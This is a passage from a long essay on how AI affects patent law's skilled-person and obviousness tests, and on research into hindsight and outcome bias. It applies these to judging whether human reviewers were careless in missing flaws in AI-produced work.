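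The association took a similar position on searches across fields. An AI tool might lead a hairbrush designer to a toothbrush patent in seconds, but the designer still needs a reason to look for one. The same limit is sensible when judging what a reviewer should have known. AI makes it easy to attach 40,000 pages of background to a file, and a reviewer who could have searched them all may have had no reason to search for the right thing.

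Two days after the request appeared, the office's director, Kathi Vidal, announced that it was not introducing a new duty to disclose the use of AI. Applicants would have to disclose it only in the rare circumstances that existing rules already covered. That left examiners without an obvious way to learn which tools are ordinary. For this reason, Truong, one of the scholars Ni reviews, wants disclosure to be mandatory. The main drawback is that applicants would have to give up trade secrets, because the office must publish information that affects patentability when it grants the patent.

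### ChatGPT before a European appeal board

European law also lets the skilled person's tools improve over time, but its first rulings on chatbots are about the narrower question of what words mean. The leading ruling is *T 1193/23* (2025), from the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO), which hear appeals against the office's decisions.

The case concerned machines that spin yarn with very fast rotors held in place by magnets. Rieter had patented a method of starting and stopping the rotors safely. The machine checks the system that controls each rotor's position, or that system's data connection, and blocks or stops the rotor if something is wrong. An earlier patent described a machine that continuously monitored the gap in the magnetic bearing. Rieter argued that the German word for "check" in its own patent, *überprüfen*, meant a single test and did not cover continuous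 monitoring. At the hearing, Rieter read out answers from ChatGPT to support this argument.

The board called the answers irrelevant because the question was how a skilled person would understand the patent. It said the growing popularity of chatbots does not justify assuming that their answers reflect that understanding at the relevant date. Users don't know what a chatbot was trained on, and its answer can depend heavily on how they word the question. The board suggested technical literature as better proof, but Rieter had submitted none and had not put ChatGPT's answers in writing either. The board found that the main claim was not new. It revoked the patent, as IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) reports.

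Hughes (2025), in *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art*, is unconvinced by the objection that models' training data is unknown, since the large models have almost certainly learned the common knowledge of most technical fields. She takes more seriously the objection that developers don't always say when a model's training data ends, and that users can't ask for an answer based only on what people knew in, say, 2015.

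Hughes's own experiment shows why this matters. She gave Anthropic's Claude the European rules on the skilled person and asked it to decide, as an expert in the tobacco industry, whether a "gathered" sheet of material in a disputed patent included a spiralled one. Claude said no and gave a sensible technical reason. But lawyers had written a lot about that dispute, and Hughes concedes that their commentary may have influenced the answer.

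In another decision, T 0535/21, a party relied on Microsoft Copilot to show that one type of chip is more secure than another. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* explains that the board accepted that Copilot might be right but wanted independent sources. An investigator who asked a chatbot whether a competent reviewer would have caught an error would face all these objections, including that nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it was correct.

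None of these rulings decides whether the skilled person may use AI to solve a technical problem. *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports an EPO judge's view that AI is forcing a reassessment of who the skilled person is, and that the obviousness threshold may need to change as the technology spreads. The judge's public remarks do not bind the boards. According to *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach* (Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues), the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI.

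### Whether AI makes everything obvious

Some lawyers fear that the threshold will rise until nothing can pass it. *Flash of Inspiration* (Perritt, 2026) presents the argument as a conversation between an engineer and a patent lawyer. AI will soon be able to invent almost anything people ask for, the argument goes, and if the skilled person has the same AI, everything it can invent is obvious. Inventions would then be plentiful, but nobody could patent them.

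Perritt's solution is to distinguish methodical experiment, which he associates with Thomas Edison, from sudden insight, which he associates with Nikola Tesla. Machines can experiment endlessly, so inventions made by experiment will become obvious. He believes that machines cannot have flashes of insight, so inventions that come from insight will remain patentable.

This conflicts with the US statute, which says that the way someone made an invention does not count against its patentability. The Supreme Court has also said that an invention need not reveal a "flash of creative genius". Suppose that one metallurgist thinks up an alloy and another finds it by testing 4,000 mixtures. Patentability depends on the alloy, so the result must be the same for both. If an ordinary metallurgist with AI would have found the alloy by testing, even the metallurgist who thought it up cannot patent it.

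Perritt's belief about machines is also doubtful, because many people would have called MAI-DxO's diagnosis of scurvy an insight if a doctor had made it.

Even if an AI can produce a solution, that solution may not be obvious, because an ordinary engineer might not have asked the right question, picked the right answer out of several wrong ones, or expected it to work. Carpmaels' *AI and inventive step* applies the European "would, not could" test by asking whether the skilled person would have used AI at all and, if so, whether they would have chosen the claimed solution. It says it is unclear whether AI is a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals yet.

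The same steps distinguish a real review from a demonstration done afterwards. It is easy to show that an AI finds the flaw when someone uploads the right page, but much harder to establish whether the reviewer would have uploaded that page and believed the warning when nine others had been false alarms.

### Which AI the skilled person should have

If the skilled person is assumed to have AI, someone has to specify which AI. The least disruptive proposal is to let the standard rise gradually on its own. Proponents argue that the ordinary engineer becomes more capable as engineers adopt better tools, and that judges will notice. Schellekens and Romm both defend versions of this proposal, and the trade association's position is close to it.

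Ni objects that the proposal comes with no procedure. This would hardly matter for a microscope, because a judge can learn from a catalogue what an ordinary one does. AI models differ more and change faster. Their performance depends on settings and training data, and even a little extra training can make a model noticeably better or worse. Under AliveCor, the skilled person may adapt known algorithms, so a court would have to estimate how an ordinary person's adjustments might have affected a model that the court can't identify.

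The standard also drifts with little warning. A reviewer could be blamed because colleagues elsewhere adopted a new tool in March and the reviewer's employer did not buy it until May.

Traficonte and Armstrong imagine a team instead of one skilled person, and suggest that the team could eventually include AI, as a real laboratory does. A team fits how people work, but Ni doubts that using one would change many results, because courts can already give one skilled person knowledge from several fields. Courts would also still have to decide which AI model the team has.

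Gurgula relies on the Genentech ruling to give the skilled person the best model available, which avoids the need to identify an average one. But Ni points out that US law requires ordinary skill, and that the best model may change several times while an inventor is at work. A judge looking back years later, after further breakthroughs, may misjudge which model was best. The rule would also disadvantage whoever owns the best model, since everything it produced would tend to look obvious.

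The best model makes more sense as a target for reviewers than as a basis for blaming them. A company that checks a system before release could reasonably be required to use the best tool it can obtain, but it would be unfair to discipline an employee for lacking a tool the company never supplied.

Abbott goes furthest, arguing in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that the skilled person should eventually become a machine. A court or patent office would choose a standard machine and ask whether it could reproduce the invention. This has an advantage over imagining a skilled human, because the court or office can run the machine instead of guessing what it would have done.

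It is hard to decide which machine to use and how to test it. As Ni argues, success may depend on data that only the inventor's company holds, and there is no obvious limit on how many attempts the machine should get. Ni also considers fully automatic inventing machines a distant prospect, but that objection weakens as AI improves. The standard also has no natural ceiling, and this problem gets worse as machines improve. Abbott himself expected that superintelligent machines, which he thought might arrive in about 25 years, would mean the end of obviousness.

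Others have tried to limit how much AI adds to the skilled person's abilities. Yanisky-Ravid and Jin would assume the skilled person has only an uncreative AI already disclosed in the prior art. Ni thinks this conflicts with the Supreme Court's insistence that the skilled person has ordinary creativity, and would make the standard for patents too low. Reinbold would ask whether a person with ordinary skill in AI would have chosen the same algorithm and training data as the inventor. This returns the focus to human choices but, like Perritt's flashes of insight, has the problem of judging how the inventor worked rather than what they invented.

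### Models archived by date

A patent examiner typically looks at an application two or three years after the inventor filed it. By then, the AI models in use at filing may no longer be available. Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, propose that the patent office keep its own models, indexed by month, year or even day, to approximate the AI that industry had at the time. Alternatively, the office could preserve old commercial models, or Congress could require developers to preserve them. The examiner, acting as a curious practitioner, would then ask the model from the filing date simple questions.

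This is the most concrete of the proposals, and it can help either side. If the old model's output leads the examiner away from the invention, that is evidence the invention was not obvious. The proposal also addresses part of the appeal boards' complaint about dates. Gierse and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Anyone who kept a copy can use it to test a patent application from later that year.

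The archive would have to hold exact versions, not just names. Haque and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly classified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March 2023 but only 2.4% in June. An engineer who asked "GPT-4" a question in June might therefore have received a different answer from one who asked in March. The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 got worse at mathematics, because all the numbers were prime and a model could produce that swing just by changing its usual answer from yes to no.

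Randomness is a bigger difficulty, because the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an archived model proposes the claimed invention in 2% of its answers, and each answer is independent. A challenger who asks 100 times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the invention at least once from 2% to 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), and could show the court only an answer that contains it.

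Gierse and colleagues ask how many runs a tribunal should require and what share of them must succeed. That share is the threshold T from the formula for missed errors. Once parties can run the skilled person's tool 100 times, they will want a number for T. They will also argue about who runs the test and which model to use. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, so a challenger could keep trying them until one gave the desired answer.

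The most serious objection is that the question the examiner types in relies on hindsight. European examiners identify the closest earlier technology, work out what problem the invention solves, and ask whether the skilled person would have reached the solution. They can only write down that problem once they have seen the invention, so the old model is given a question that, as Gierse and colleagues put it, could not have existed at the time.

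The pedal case shows how much of the answer a question can give away. An examiner might ask an archived model where to put an electronic sensor on Asano's pedal so that the wires don't chafe. The fixed pivot is an easy answer, but the question assumes that an engineer would have started with Asano's pedal, which the parties disputed.

Haque and colleagues recognise this risk. They suggest that examiners consider how unusual the inventor's prompt was, and whether similar prompts fail. They add that if an examiner can't easily reproduce the invention with AI from the period, it should count as non-obvious by definition. This rule goes too far, because an examiner who writes poor prompts would grant patents that a more skilled examiner would refuse.

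A more modest use of old models would treat their output like the opinion of an expert witness. Gierse and colleagues describe this as a middle course, in which the parties submit results and the tribunal decides how much weight to give them. The challenger may also have to show that the skilled person would have used the model. This version seems the easiest to defend, because it can use an old model without treating it as the skilled person. It still needs human experts who can say what people in the field would have asked.

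### When real practitioners have better tools than the fictional one

Most of these proposals try to stop AI from making the skilled person too strong, but Ni describes the opposite risk. Drug companies keep their best data and models secret, and patent law credits the skilled person only with public knowledge. The skilled person in a drug case may therefore have weaker AI than real chemists in the industry.

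Suppose five companies have private models that would each find a molecule in an afternoon, while the best public model would probably miss it. Finding the molecule is routine for anyone likely to need it. But it would surprise a skilled person using public models, so the first company to file may get a patent. A court can't infer from this surprise how hard the molecule was to find, because the surprise comes from the difference in tools.

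The gap may be wide. Companies complain that even where they have shared data, the public datasets for a given task are usually smaller than those large firms hold privately. Outsiders also cannot easily measure the gap. Rai found that relatively few of the patents held by drug companies built around AI mentioned using it.

Haque and colleagues argue instead that a model trained on highly specialised, proprietary data can outperform its ordinary competitors, much as a gifted inventor outperforms an ordinary worker, and that this could help show that its output was not obvious. Ni warns that such a rule would favour established companies with valuable databases and encourage them to share less. Ni has the better argument if most serious competitors have similar data, since the advantage is then ordinary within the industry. If only one company has such data, the comparison with a gifted inventor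 is more persuasive.

Forcing companies to reveal their models would narrow the gap, but a patent applicant may not be free to disclose the model it used. Drug companies increasingly rent or share models built by AI specialists, under contracts that forbid disclosure. Ni cites a 2021 agreement between Bayer and the AI company Exscientia as an example. Ebrahim has proposed rewarding voluntary disclosure with faster examination and lower fees, but the fee discount would be small compared with the value of a secret model.

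The same gap could arise in judging missed errors. An AI developer may review its products with an internal model that is better than any on sale. If a regulator assumes that the hypothetical reviewer has only public tools, the developer will pass easily, even if its review was careless by its own standards.

A regulator doesn't have to accept that result. Patent law excludes secret knowledge partly because an inventor had no way of learning it, and that reason doesn't apply when the secret tool belongs to the organisation under investigation. An investigator with access to the developer's records could ask what a competent reviewer would have found with the tools the developer's reviewers actually had. But a developer could then lower the standard it is judged by if it withheld its best model from its reviewers, so a rule would also need to set a minimum toolset.

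### Evidence from outcomes, and replacing the test

Courts already have some ways to judge an invention without describing the skilled person in detail. They can ask whether people had long wanted a solution, whether others had tried and failed, and whether the results surprised experts. Fabris hopes that long-standing need in particular will protect drug patents from AI, because a court can recognise such a need without understanding how a model works.

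AI also weakens this evidence. Lemley observes that a shock such as AI may let everyone do what had long been impossible. In that case, twenty years of earlier failure show only that the old tools were inadequate. The same problem arises when reviewers excuse a missed error by pointing to others who missed it. If four auditors missed a false invoice between 2019 and 2022, their failure is a good excuse for a fifth auditor only if the fifth had similar tools.

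Ni concludes that the skilled person test is poorly suited to drugs discovered with AI and proposes replacing it. A new drug would have to show "inventive commercial viability", meaning that it is a real technical advance and has some prospect of reaching patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already assesses new medicines, would supply most of the evidence.

The process would begin with a fast-track programme for drugs developed with AI. To join, a company would tell the FDA about its model, training data and training process. The FDA would assess safety and effectiveness and compare the molecule with similar ones in its records. It would then carry out its usual 30-day review of the company's request to begin human trials. Finally, it would pass selected findings to the patent office, which would make the decision.

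Drug companies have good reasons to tell the patent office as little as possible, but they give the FDA a great deal of information because they need its permission and it must keep their secrets. The FDA can also share some confidential information with other agencies under written agreements. Ni proposes changing the law, if necessary, so that the patent office would not have to publish what the FDA shares.

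Timing is a bigger obstacle. Ni says companies usually apply for a patent before they begin the laboratory and animal studies they need before they can ask to test a drug on people. Under the new test, they would have to pay for those studies without knowing whether they could get a patent, which would discourage the investment Ni wants to protect. Permission to begin a trial is also weak evidence of commercial viability, since only 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials win US approval, according to PhRMA.

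The word "inventive" also leaves open the old question of how large an advance deserves a patent, even if the FDA reports that a molecule differs from earlier ones and works better. Ni would let the patent office rely on the FDA's view or develop its own benchmarks. Either way, officials would have to decide what counts as more than routine in an industry where AI keeps changing what is routine.

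A regulator could similarly abandon the hypothetical reviewer by making a company pay for the harm a flaw causes, whether or not anyone could have found the flaw. A court would then not have to decide which models were available at the time of the review, but the rule would not help a professional body decide whether the engineer who signed off the work had been careless.

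## Hindsight bias and the rules meant to limit it

Investigators who judge the footbridge engineer already know where the mistake was, so *hindsight bias* can make it look easier to find than it was. They might think that 90 out of 100 engineers would have found it when the true number is 62.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. An investigator with this bias might accept the figure of 62 but still demand more of the engineer because people got hurt. In the formula for missed errors, hindsight bias inflates the detection rate D, and outcome bias in effect lowers the threshold T.

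### The first experiments

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias by giving people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. As *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) explains, one group estimated how likely each ending was without learning which had happened. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened, and asked what they would have thought without that information. At least three of these groups had therefore heard something false, yet each group tended to rate the ending it was told had happened as more likely than the other groups did.

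MediaCat's *I knew it all along* reports an average difference of about 11 percentage points. A few people who thought they knew the ending said it had been 100% certain, and nobody in the uninformed group did. Even an error this modest can change a verdict. In the footbridge example, 41% of newly qualified engineers would find the mistake. An investigator who overestimates this by 11 points gets 52%, which turns an excusable miss into a fault if T is 50%.

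Later work mostly supports Fischhoff. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) cites a review of 122 studies, which concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions, and a review of 95 studies on what makes it stronger or weaker. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, even though their memories of their own predictions shifted towards it. The bias is common enough to plan for, but an investigator can't correct for it by subtracting 11 points from every estimate.

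*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a 1988 study in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling every participant the risk. Participants learned that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, then judged a surgeon's decision to operate. They thought better of the decision when told the patient had lived, although the risk was the same.

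Experts in the relevant field show this bias too. In another study that Peters describes, anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Ratings of appropriate care fell by 31% when the anaesthetists believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

### A flood and a missed tumour

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias using a negligence case adapted from a real dispute about a city's drawbridge. In winter, debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood upstream, unless the city paid an operator to watch the river and raise the bridge in time.

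One group of participants acted as city planners deciding whether to hire the operator. The background information encouraged them to say yes if they put the chance of flood damage above 10%. Other participants acted as jurors. They learned that the city had hired nobody and that debris had caused a flood, which damaged a bakery. Their instructions encouraged them to hold the city responsible if the chance of flood damage had been above 10% beforehand.

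*When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the planners wanted an operator, but 56.9% of the jurors thought the city should have hired one. Some jurors also received a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and advice to think of other ways events might have gone, but this made no difference.

The two groups differed in their tasks as well as in what they knew. Planners were spending a city's money and jurors were settling a dispute, which may explain some of the gap. The result is still worrying for anyone who has to judge a precaution after an accident.

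The closest evidence on missed errors comes from radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) quotes Leonard Berlin, who has written extensively about radiologists' mistakes. Berlin observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even the jurors can see it, and it is then hard to convince them that a specialist "trained and paid for seeing the lesion" should be excused for missing it.

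Brady also lists a 1993 study of old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer found signs of it in 41% of the scans, while reviewers who knew what doctors had found later saw signs in 75%. If T is 50%, the average miss is excusable at the first rate and a fault at the second. The first rate is much closer to the detection rate that a court needs, but because it is an average, it can't settle whether a miss on a particular scan was a fault.

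In a decision that Berlin quotes, a Wisconsin appeals court avoided the problem by holding that a doctor's negligence depends on whether the doctor used the skill and care that an average doctor would have used, not on whether an average doctor should have detected the abnormality. A radiologist can follow every proper procedure and still miss something that most colleagues would have seen. The court's rule is better for assigning blame, but a court can apply it only if it knows what a careful review consists of.

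### Mock patent cases

Hindsight is a particular problem in patent law because a judge has to know what the invention is before deciding whether it was obvious. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports an experiment testing how much that knowledge matters. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes the experiment in detail and then criticises it.

Mandel gave law students about a page of information on a technical problem and the existing technology. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste. Both problems came from real patents. The first inventor had marked finger positions on a ball, and the second had put salt into the lure's plastic.

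One group of students judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill, without having read about the invention. The hindsight group read the same page plus a description of the invention. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* repeated the comparison while the pedal case, *KSR v. Teleflex*, was before the Supreme Court. Some participants in this second study read about earlier technology that included an explicit suggestion to combine existing ideas, and others read a version without the suggestion. 271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) gives the percentages for the second study.

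| Scenario | Obvious in foresight | Obvious in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (first study) | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure (first study) | 23% | 59% |
| No suggestion to combine ideas (second study) | 42% | 71% |
| Explicit suggestion (second study) | 49% | 85% |

In the second study, the explicit suggestion raised the foresight figure by only seven points, though it is the sort of evidence that is supposed to matter. Knowledge of the invention, which participants were meant to set aside, raised the figures by 29 and 36 points.

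Mandel tried several remedies. One was a warning to participants, adapted from real jury instructions, to disregard both the inventor's solution and the fact that the inventor had found one. It did not help, and neither did explaining the suggestion test or the Supreme Court's procedure from the plough case. Mandel still wanted to keep the suggestion test, because it did no harm in the experiment and might help with more complex technology.

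People who judged an invention obvious in hindsight were more confident than those who judged it obvious in foresight, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). An expert's certainty that a colleague should have caught an error is therefore poor evidence that the expert is right. The same summary reports that judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less so. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison*, a later study comparing real decisions, found some possible support for the idea that technical training reduces the bias a little.

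### Whether hindsight really made people wrong

Lunney and Johnson accept that Mandel's groups gave different answers but doubt that this proves bias. They point out that the foresight group had to say whether *a* solution would be obvious, while the hindsight group had to judge a particular one. They also argue that participants received only a page of information, far less than a court would hear, and may have relied on the solution because they had little else to go on. Their most important objection is that a gap between two groups does not show which group is closer to the truth.

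They ran their own experiment about designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Of the students who did not know the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who knew it.

A third group learned that someone had solved the problem and saw four possible solutions, without knowing which was the real one. Only 38% thought the real one was obvious. A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four solutions, and 58% of them thought the real one was obvious.

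Lunney and Johnson think the fourth group came closest to real engineers, because its members had worked on the problem. Its result was statistically indistinguishable from the 70% in the hindsight group. They suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is, and that hindsight corrects this.

The objection to Mandel's wording is fair, though the problem is hard to avoid, since nobody can ask a foresight group about a particular solution without revealing it. But the toothbrush experiment is weak support for the larger claim. The fourth group's 58% is slightly closer to the foresight result than to the hindsight one. The group had only 50 members, so the failure to find a difference from 70% doesn't show that there wasn't one. Order seems to have mattered too, because 90% of the third group thought the first solution on the list was obvious, compared with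 56% of the fourth. Writing down an idea for a toothbrush also doesn't give students the expertise of a dental engineer.

Experts also show hindsight bias, and lack of training can't explain it in their case. In a 1988 study that Peters describes, physicians and medical students ranked five possible diagnoses for real cases. Among those who didn't know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first. Among those who knew it and tried to answer as if they didn't, 50% did. The mammogram study found a similar gap.

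Lunney and Johnson are right that a court can overcorrect for hindsight. Between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason in about 65% of the cases that patent owners lost. That share averaged less than 15% in the Federal Circuit's first two decades, and by 2005 it was below 5%. They attribute the decline partly to judges' fear of hindsight, though the court's friendlier attitude to patents also contributed. After the pedal case, the share rose to nearly 20%.

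They also argue that patents should depend on how difficult an invention turned out to be, rather than how difficult it looked at the start. That standard is reasonable for deciding what the public should pay for, but it is a poor way to assign blame, because a reviewer has to decide how to do the check before anyone knows which part of it will be difficult.

### When a miss is evidence of carelessness

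A miss can be evidence of carelessness, so investigators should not ignore outcomes altogether. Wittlin argues that courts are too quick to exclude evidence about outcomes. Under Wittlin's test, an outcome is relevant if it was more likely on one side's account of events than on the other's.

Her example is Sherrod v. Berry (1988). A police officer shot a driver who, according to the officer, had reached into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed, but a majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not hear this because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved. An unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun, so the fact that he had none bears on whether the officer's account is true.

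Bayes' rule shows how much a miss should change an investigator's mind:

P(careless | miss) = P(miss | careless) × P(careless) ÷ P(miss)

The left side is the probability that a reviewer was careless, given that they missed the flaw. Suppose 10% of 1,000 reviewers are careless. Careful reviewers miss a fairly easy flaw 10% of the time, and careless ones miss it 40% of the time. For a very hard flaw, the rates are 90% and 95%.

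| | Careless reviewers who miss it | Careful reviewers who miss it | Chance that someone who missed it was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy flaw | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40 ÷ 130 ≈ 31% |
| Very hard flaw | 95 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 95 ÷ 905 ≈ 10.5% |

Missing the easy flaw triples the probability that the reviewer was careless, from 10% to about 31%, while missing the hard one barely changes it. As flaws move beyond what any human can find, the miss rates of careful and careless reviewers both approach 100%, so a miss is almost no evidence of carelessness. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as whether the reviewer opened the files and ran the required tests.

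The damage that follows a missed flaw is usually no evidence of whether the reviewer was careless. Suppose one missed flaw in 20 causes an accident, regardless of who missed it. Of the 130 reviewers who missed the easy flaw, on average 2 careless and 4.5 careful ones will have accidents. The chance that a reviewer who had an accident was careless is still about 31%. An investigator who thinks worse of a reviewer because of the accident is showing outcome bias.

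An accident can still be evidence about the risk. Before the flood, a juror might have thought that the yearly chance of one was equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After a flood, Bayes' rule makes the 20% figure 80% likely. The juror can reasonably conclude that the danger was probably above 10%, so some of the gap that Kamin and Rachlinski found may not be bias. But the city had to decide without that information, so the flood doesn't show that the city could have known the danger was high.

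An exception applies if the city knew more than it admits. Sanchirico argues that it is rational to use an outcome to judge what other people knew if they were well placed to know and may now be unable or unwilling to say. Human reviewers are often in this position. An investigator has to infer less from the result if software recorded which pages the reviewer opened, which warnings appeared and how long the reviewer spent on each.

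Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of flaws. If reviewers catch 90% of 100 easy flaws and 10% of 100 hard ones, they will miss 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones. Most of the flaws that reach an investigator are therefore hard to catch, even though each looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

### Warning people about hindsight

Telling people about hindsight bias is easy, but most of the evidence suggests it does little to help. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre, compares such biases to optical illusions, which persist after people learn about them. It describes experiments in which people who had been told about the biases still could not correct for them.

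In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) thinks that most warnings fail because jurors get them after hearing the facts. To test this, Conklin had 132 people read about either a political rally that led to two killings or a practical joke that injured an elderly person. Half first read a warning that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. The average estimate of the likelihood of injury was 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it.

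There was no foresight group, so nobody knows whether 41.9% was closer to the right answer. The warning might only have made people give lower numbers. Conklin also describes a study of jurors judging auditors, in which a plain definition of hindsight bias had no effect but a stronger version, stating that it was "inappropriate and unfair" to use information the auditors didn't have, worked. This version may also have made jurors favour the defendant without making them more accurate.

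An organisation that investigates AI failures could easily warn its staff about hindsight bias before they open the file, but it should not assume that the warning has eliminated the bias.

### The failure of others

Evidence from before the event is harder for hindsight to distort. In 1897, a US court upheld a patent on an improvement to the sewing machine. The judges admitted that the improvement now looked very simple, but the trade employed many skilled mechanics and none of them had thought of it for 20 years. Lunney and Johnson describe the case as part of a long tradition in which courts answered claims of obviousness by asking why nobody else had come up with the invention.

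Patent lawyers call this objective evidence. Another example is a long-felt need for a solution. Commercial success also counts, but it comes after the invention and may owe more to advertising than to the invention's merit.

In Mandel's first study, evidence of this kind did not remove the bias. That result casts doubt on how mock jurors use such evidence, but the evidence is still worth considering, and an investigator can quantify it. Suppose someone claims that a competent reviewer would find a flaw 60% of the time, but five other competent teams examined the same AI-written program and all missed it. If the claim were right and the teams worked independently, all five would miss the flaw only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so the 60% estimate is probably much too high.

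The five teams' misses may not be independent. If all five searched for flaws with the same AI model, and that model could not recognise this type of flaw, their five misses may be little more informative than one. The investigator would have to find out which tools each team used.

Long-felt need also has a counterpart in AI oversight. If a developer offered a reward for a certain type of flaw for two years before anyone found one, that is good evidence that the flaw was hard to find, provided capable people were trying to win the reward.

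### "Would", not "could"

European patent examiners ask the "would, not could" question as part of their problem-solution method, which starts from the technical problem that the invention solves. The European Patent Office's guidelines forbid examiners from including hints of the solution in their statement of that problem.

The plough case shows why the wording matters. Graham's clamp worked better than earlier ones, but at the time nobody fully understood why. During the litigation, his lawyer suggested that it let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court reasoned that an engineer who knew the value of this flexing would immediately have seen what to do. As Lunney and Johnson point out, the Court had used Graham's own insight against him. Karshtedt (2023), in *Nonobviousness*, adds that the Court said little about timing, which is critical to the test.

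American courts have since objected to questions of this kind. IPWatchdog (2016) cites Mintz, in which a trial court asked whether it would be obvious to "fix each point of intersection" of certain strands. Fixing those points was the invention itself, so the Federal Circuit called the question a prohibited use of hindsight.

An investigator can easily make the same mistake. Asking an expert "Would a competent engineer have noticed that this figure was in pounds-force?" reveals where the error is. A fairer question is what checks a competent engineer would have made on the whole spreadsheet in eight hours. The expert should answer it before learning where the error was.

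For an AI failure, the investigator could also divide the question into steps. Perhaps 80% of competent reviewers would have opened the relevant log, 60% of those would have run the right test, and 70% of those would have believed the alert. Multiplying these gives a detection rate of about 34%. Someone who already knows about the flaw may consider only the last step, where the 70% rate makes the reviewer look clearly at fault. The estimate will be too low if it omits other ways reviewers could have found the flaw.

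Mandel tested American jury instructions rather than the European steps, so those results don't show how well this safeguard works when the examiner has already seen the invention. The safeguard would still improve an investigation, because people can read the question and object to its wording before anyone answers it.

### Separate decisions

A court can also withhold information until jurors have made the decision it might distort. In an ordinary injury case, this means holding one trial about fault and a second about compensation. Under Mandel's proposal for patent cases, jurors would consider the problem and the earlier technology before learning what the invention was. They would then write down reasons why someone might not have achieved it (271 Patent Blog, 2006).

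Peters cites mock trials in which defendants won more often when jurors decided fault before hearing about the injuries, though plaintiffs who did win received more money. Conklin calls the evidence on hindsight bias itself mixed. Even when a trial is split this way, jurors can guess that somebody got hurt because there is a trial, and an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage. Splitting a trial also costs more and can require witnesses to appear twice.

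Most of these obstacles disappear when reviewers are judging a digital file. An investigator can give the original AI output to new reviewers, mixed with ordinary files, without mentioning an accident. This kind of blind review is the most useful of the legal safeguards for AI failures, and it is close to what the mammogram researchers did. It hides both the damage and the location of the flaw. An ordinary split trial hides only the damage, so it is better suited to limiting outcome bias than hindsight bias.

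It fails if the accident is so well known that every reviewer recognises the file. The toothbrush experiment suggests a fallback. Only 38% of students who saw the real solution among four candidates called it obvious, compared with 70% of those who saw it alone. An investigator could likewise show experts several suspected flaws without saying which one caused the accident. The order should vary between experts, because the first item on the toothbrush list had an advantage.

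### Professional custom

Rachlinski has suggested relying on standards that existed before the accident, such as reliable customs of the trade. If most engineers reconcile the units in a spreadsheet before they check the loads, a court can ask whether this engineer did so, and it doesn't have to imagine what the engineer might have noticed.

Courts already use custom in this way. Mandel notes that common industry practice can guide a judgement about negligence but generally doesn't help decide what is obvious. In most US negligence cases custom is only evidence, because an entire industry can be careless. The classic example is The T.J. Hooper (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had had working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable.

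Peters opposes giving custom more weight just to offset hindsight bias. The legal system also has features that favour defendants, including jurors' suspicion of people who sue and the difficulty of bringing a claim. A reform that removes only the errors that help plaintiffs could make verdicts less accurate overall. Peters would first test more even-handed changes, such as separate trials and letting jurors take notes.

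Customs for reviewing AI are new, and the tools change quickly. A written review procedure can substitute for established custom if the organisation adopts it before the work begins. It might specify which tests to run, which warnings a person must read and when to call a specialist. An investigator can then compare the reviewer's records with the procedure, much as the Wisconsin court wanted to judge the radiologist's care rather than the result. Almost any reviewer could satisfy a weak procedure, so someone other than the reviewers' employer needs to judge whether it was good enough at the time.

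### Repairs made after the accident

After an accident, a sensible owner often fixes the cause. A jury might take this as an admission that the owner should have fixed it earlier. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect.

The rule exists mainly because owners might put off repairs if the repairs could be used against them in court. The other reason is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since an owner can learn about a danger from the accident itself. In an English railway case of 1869, Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before.

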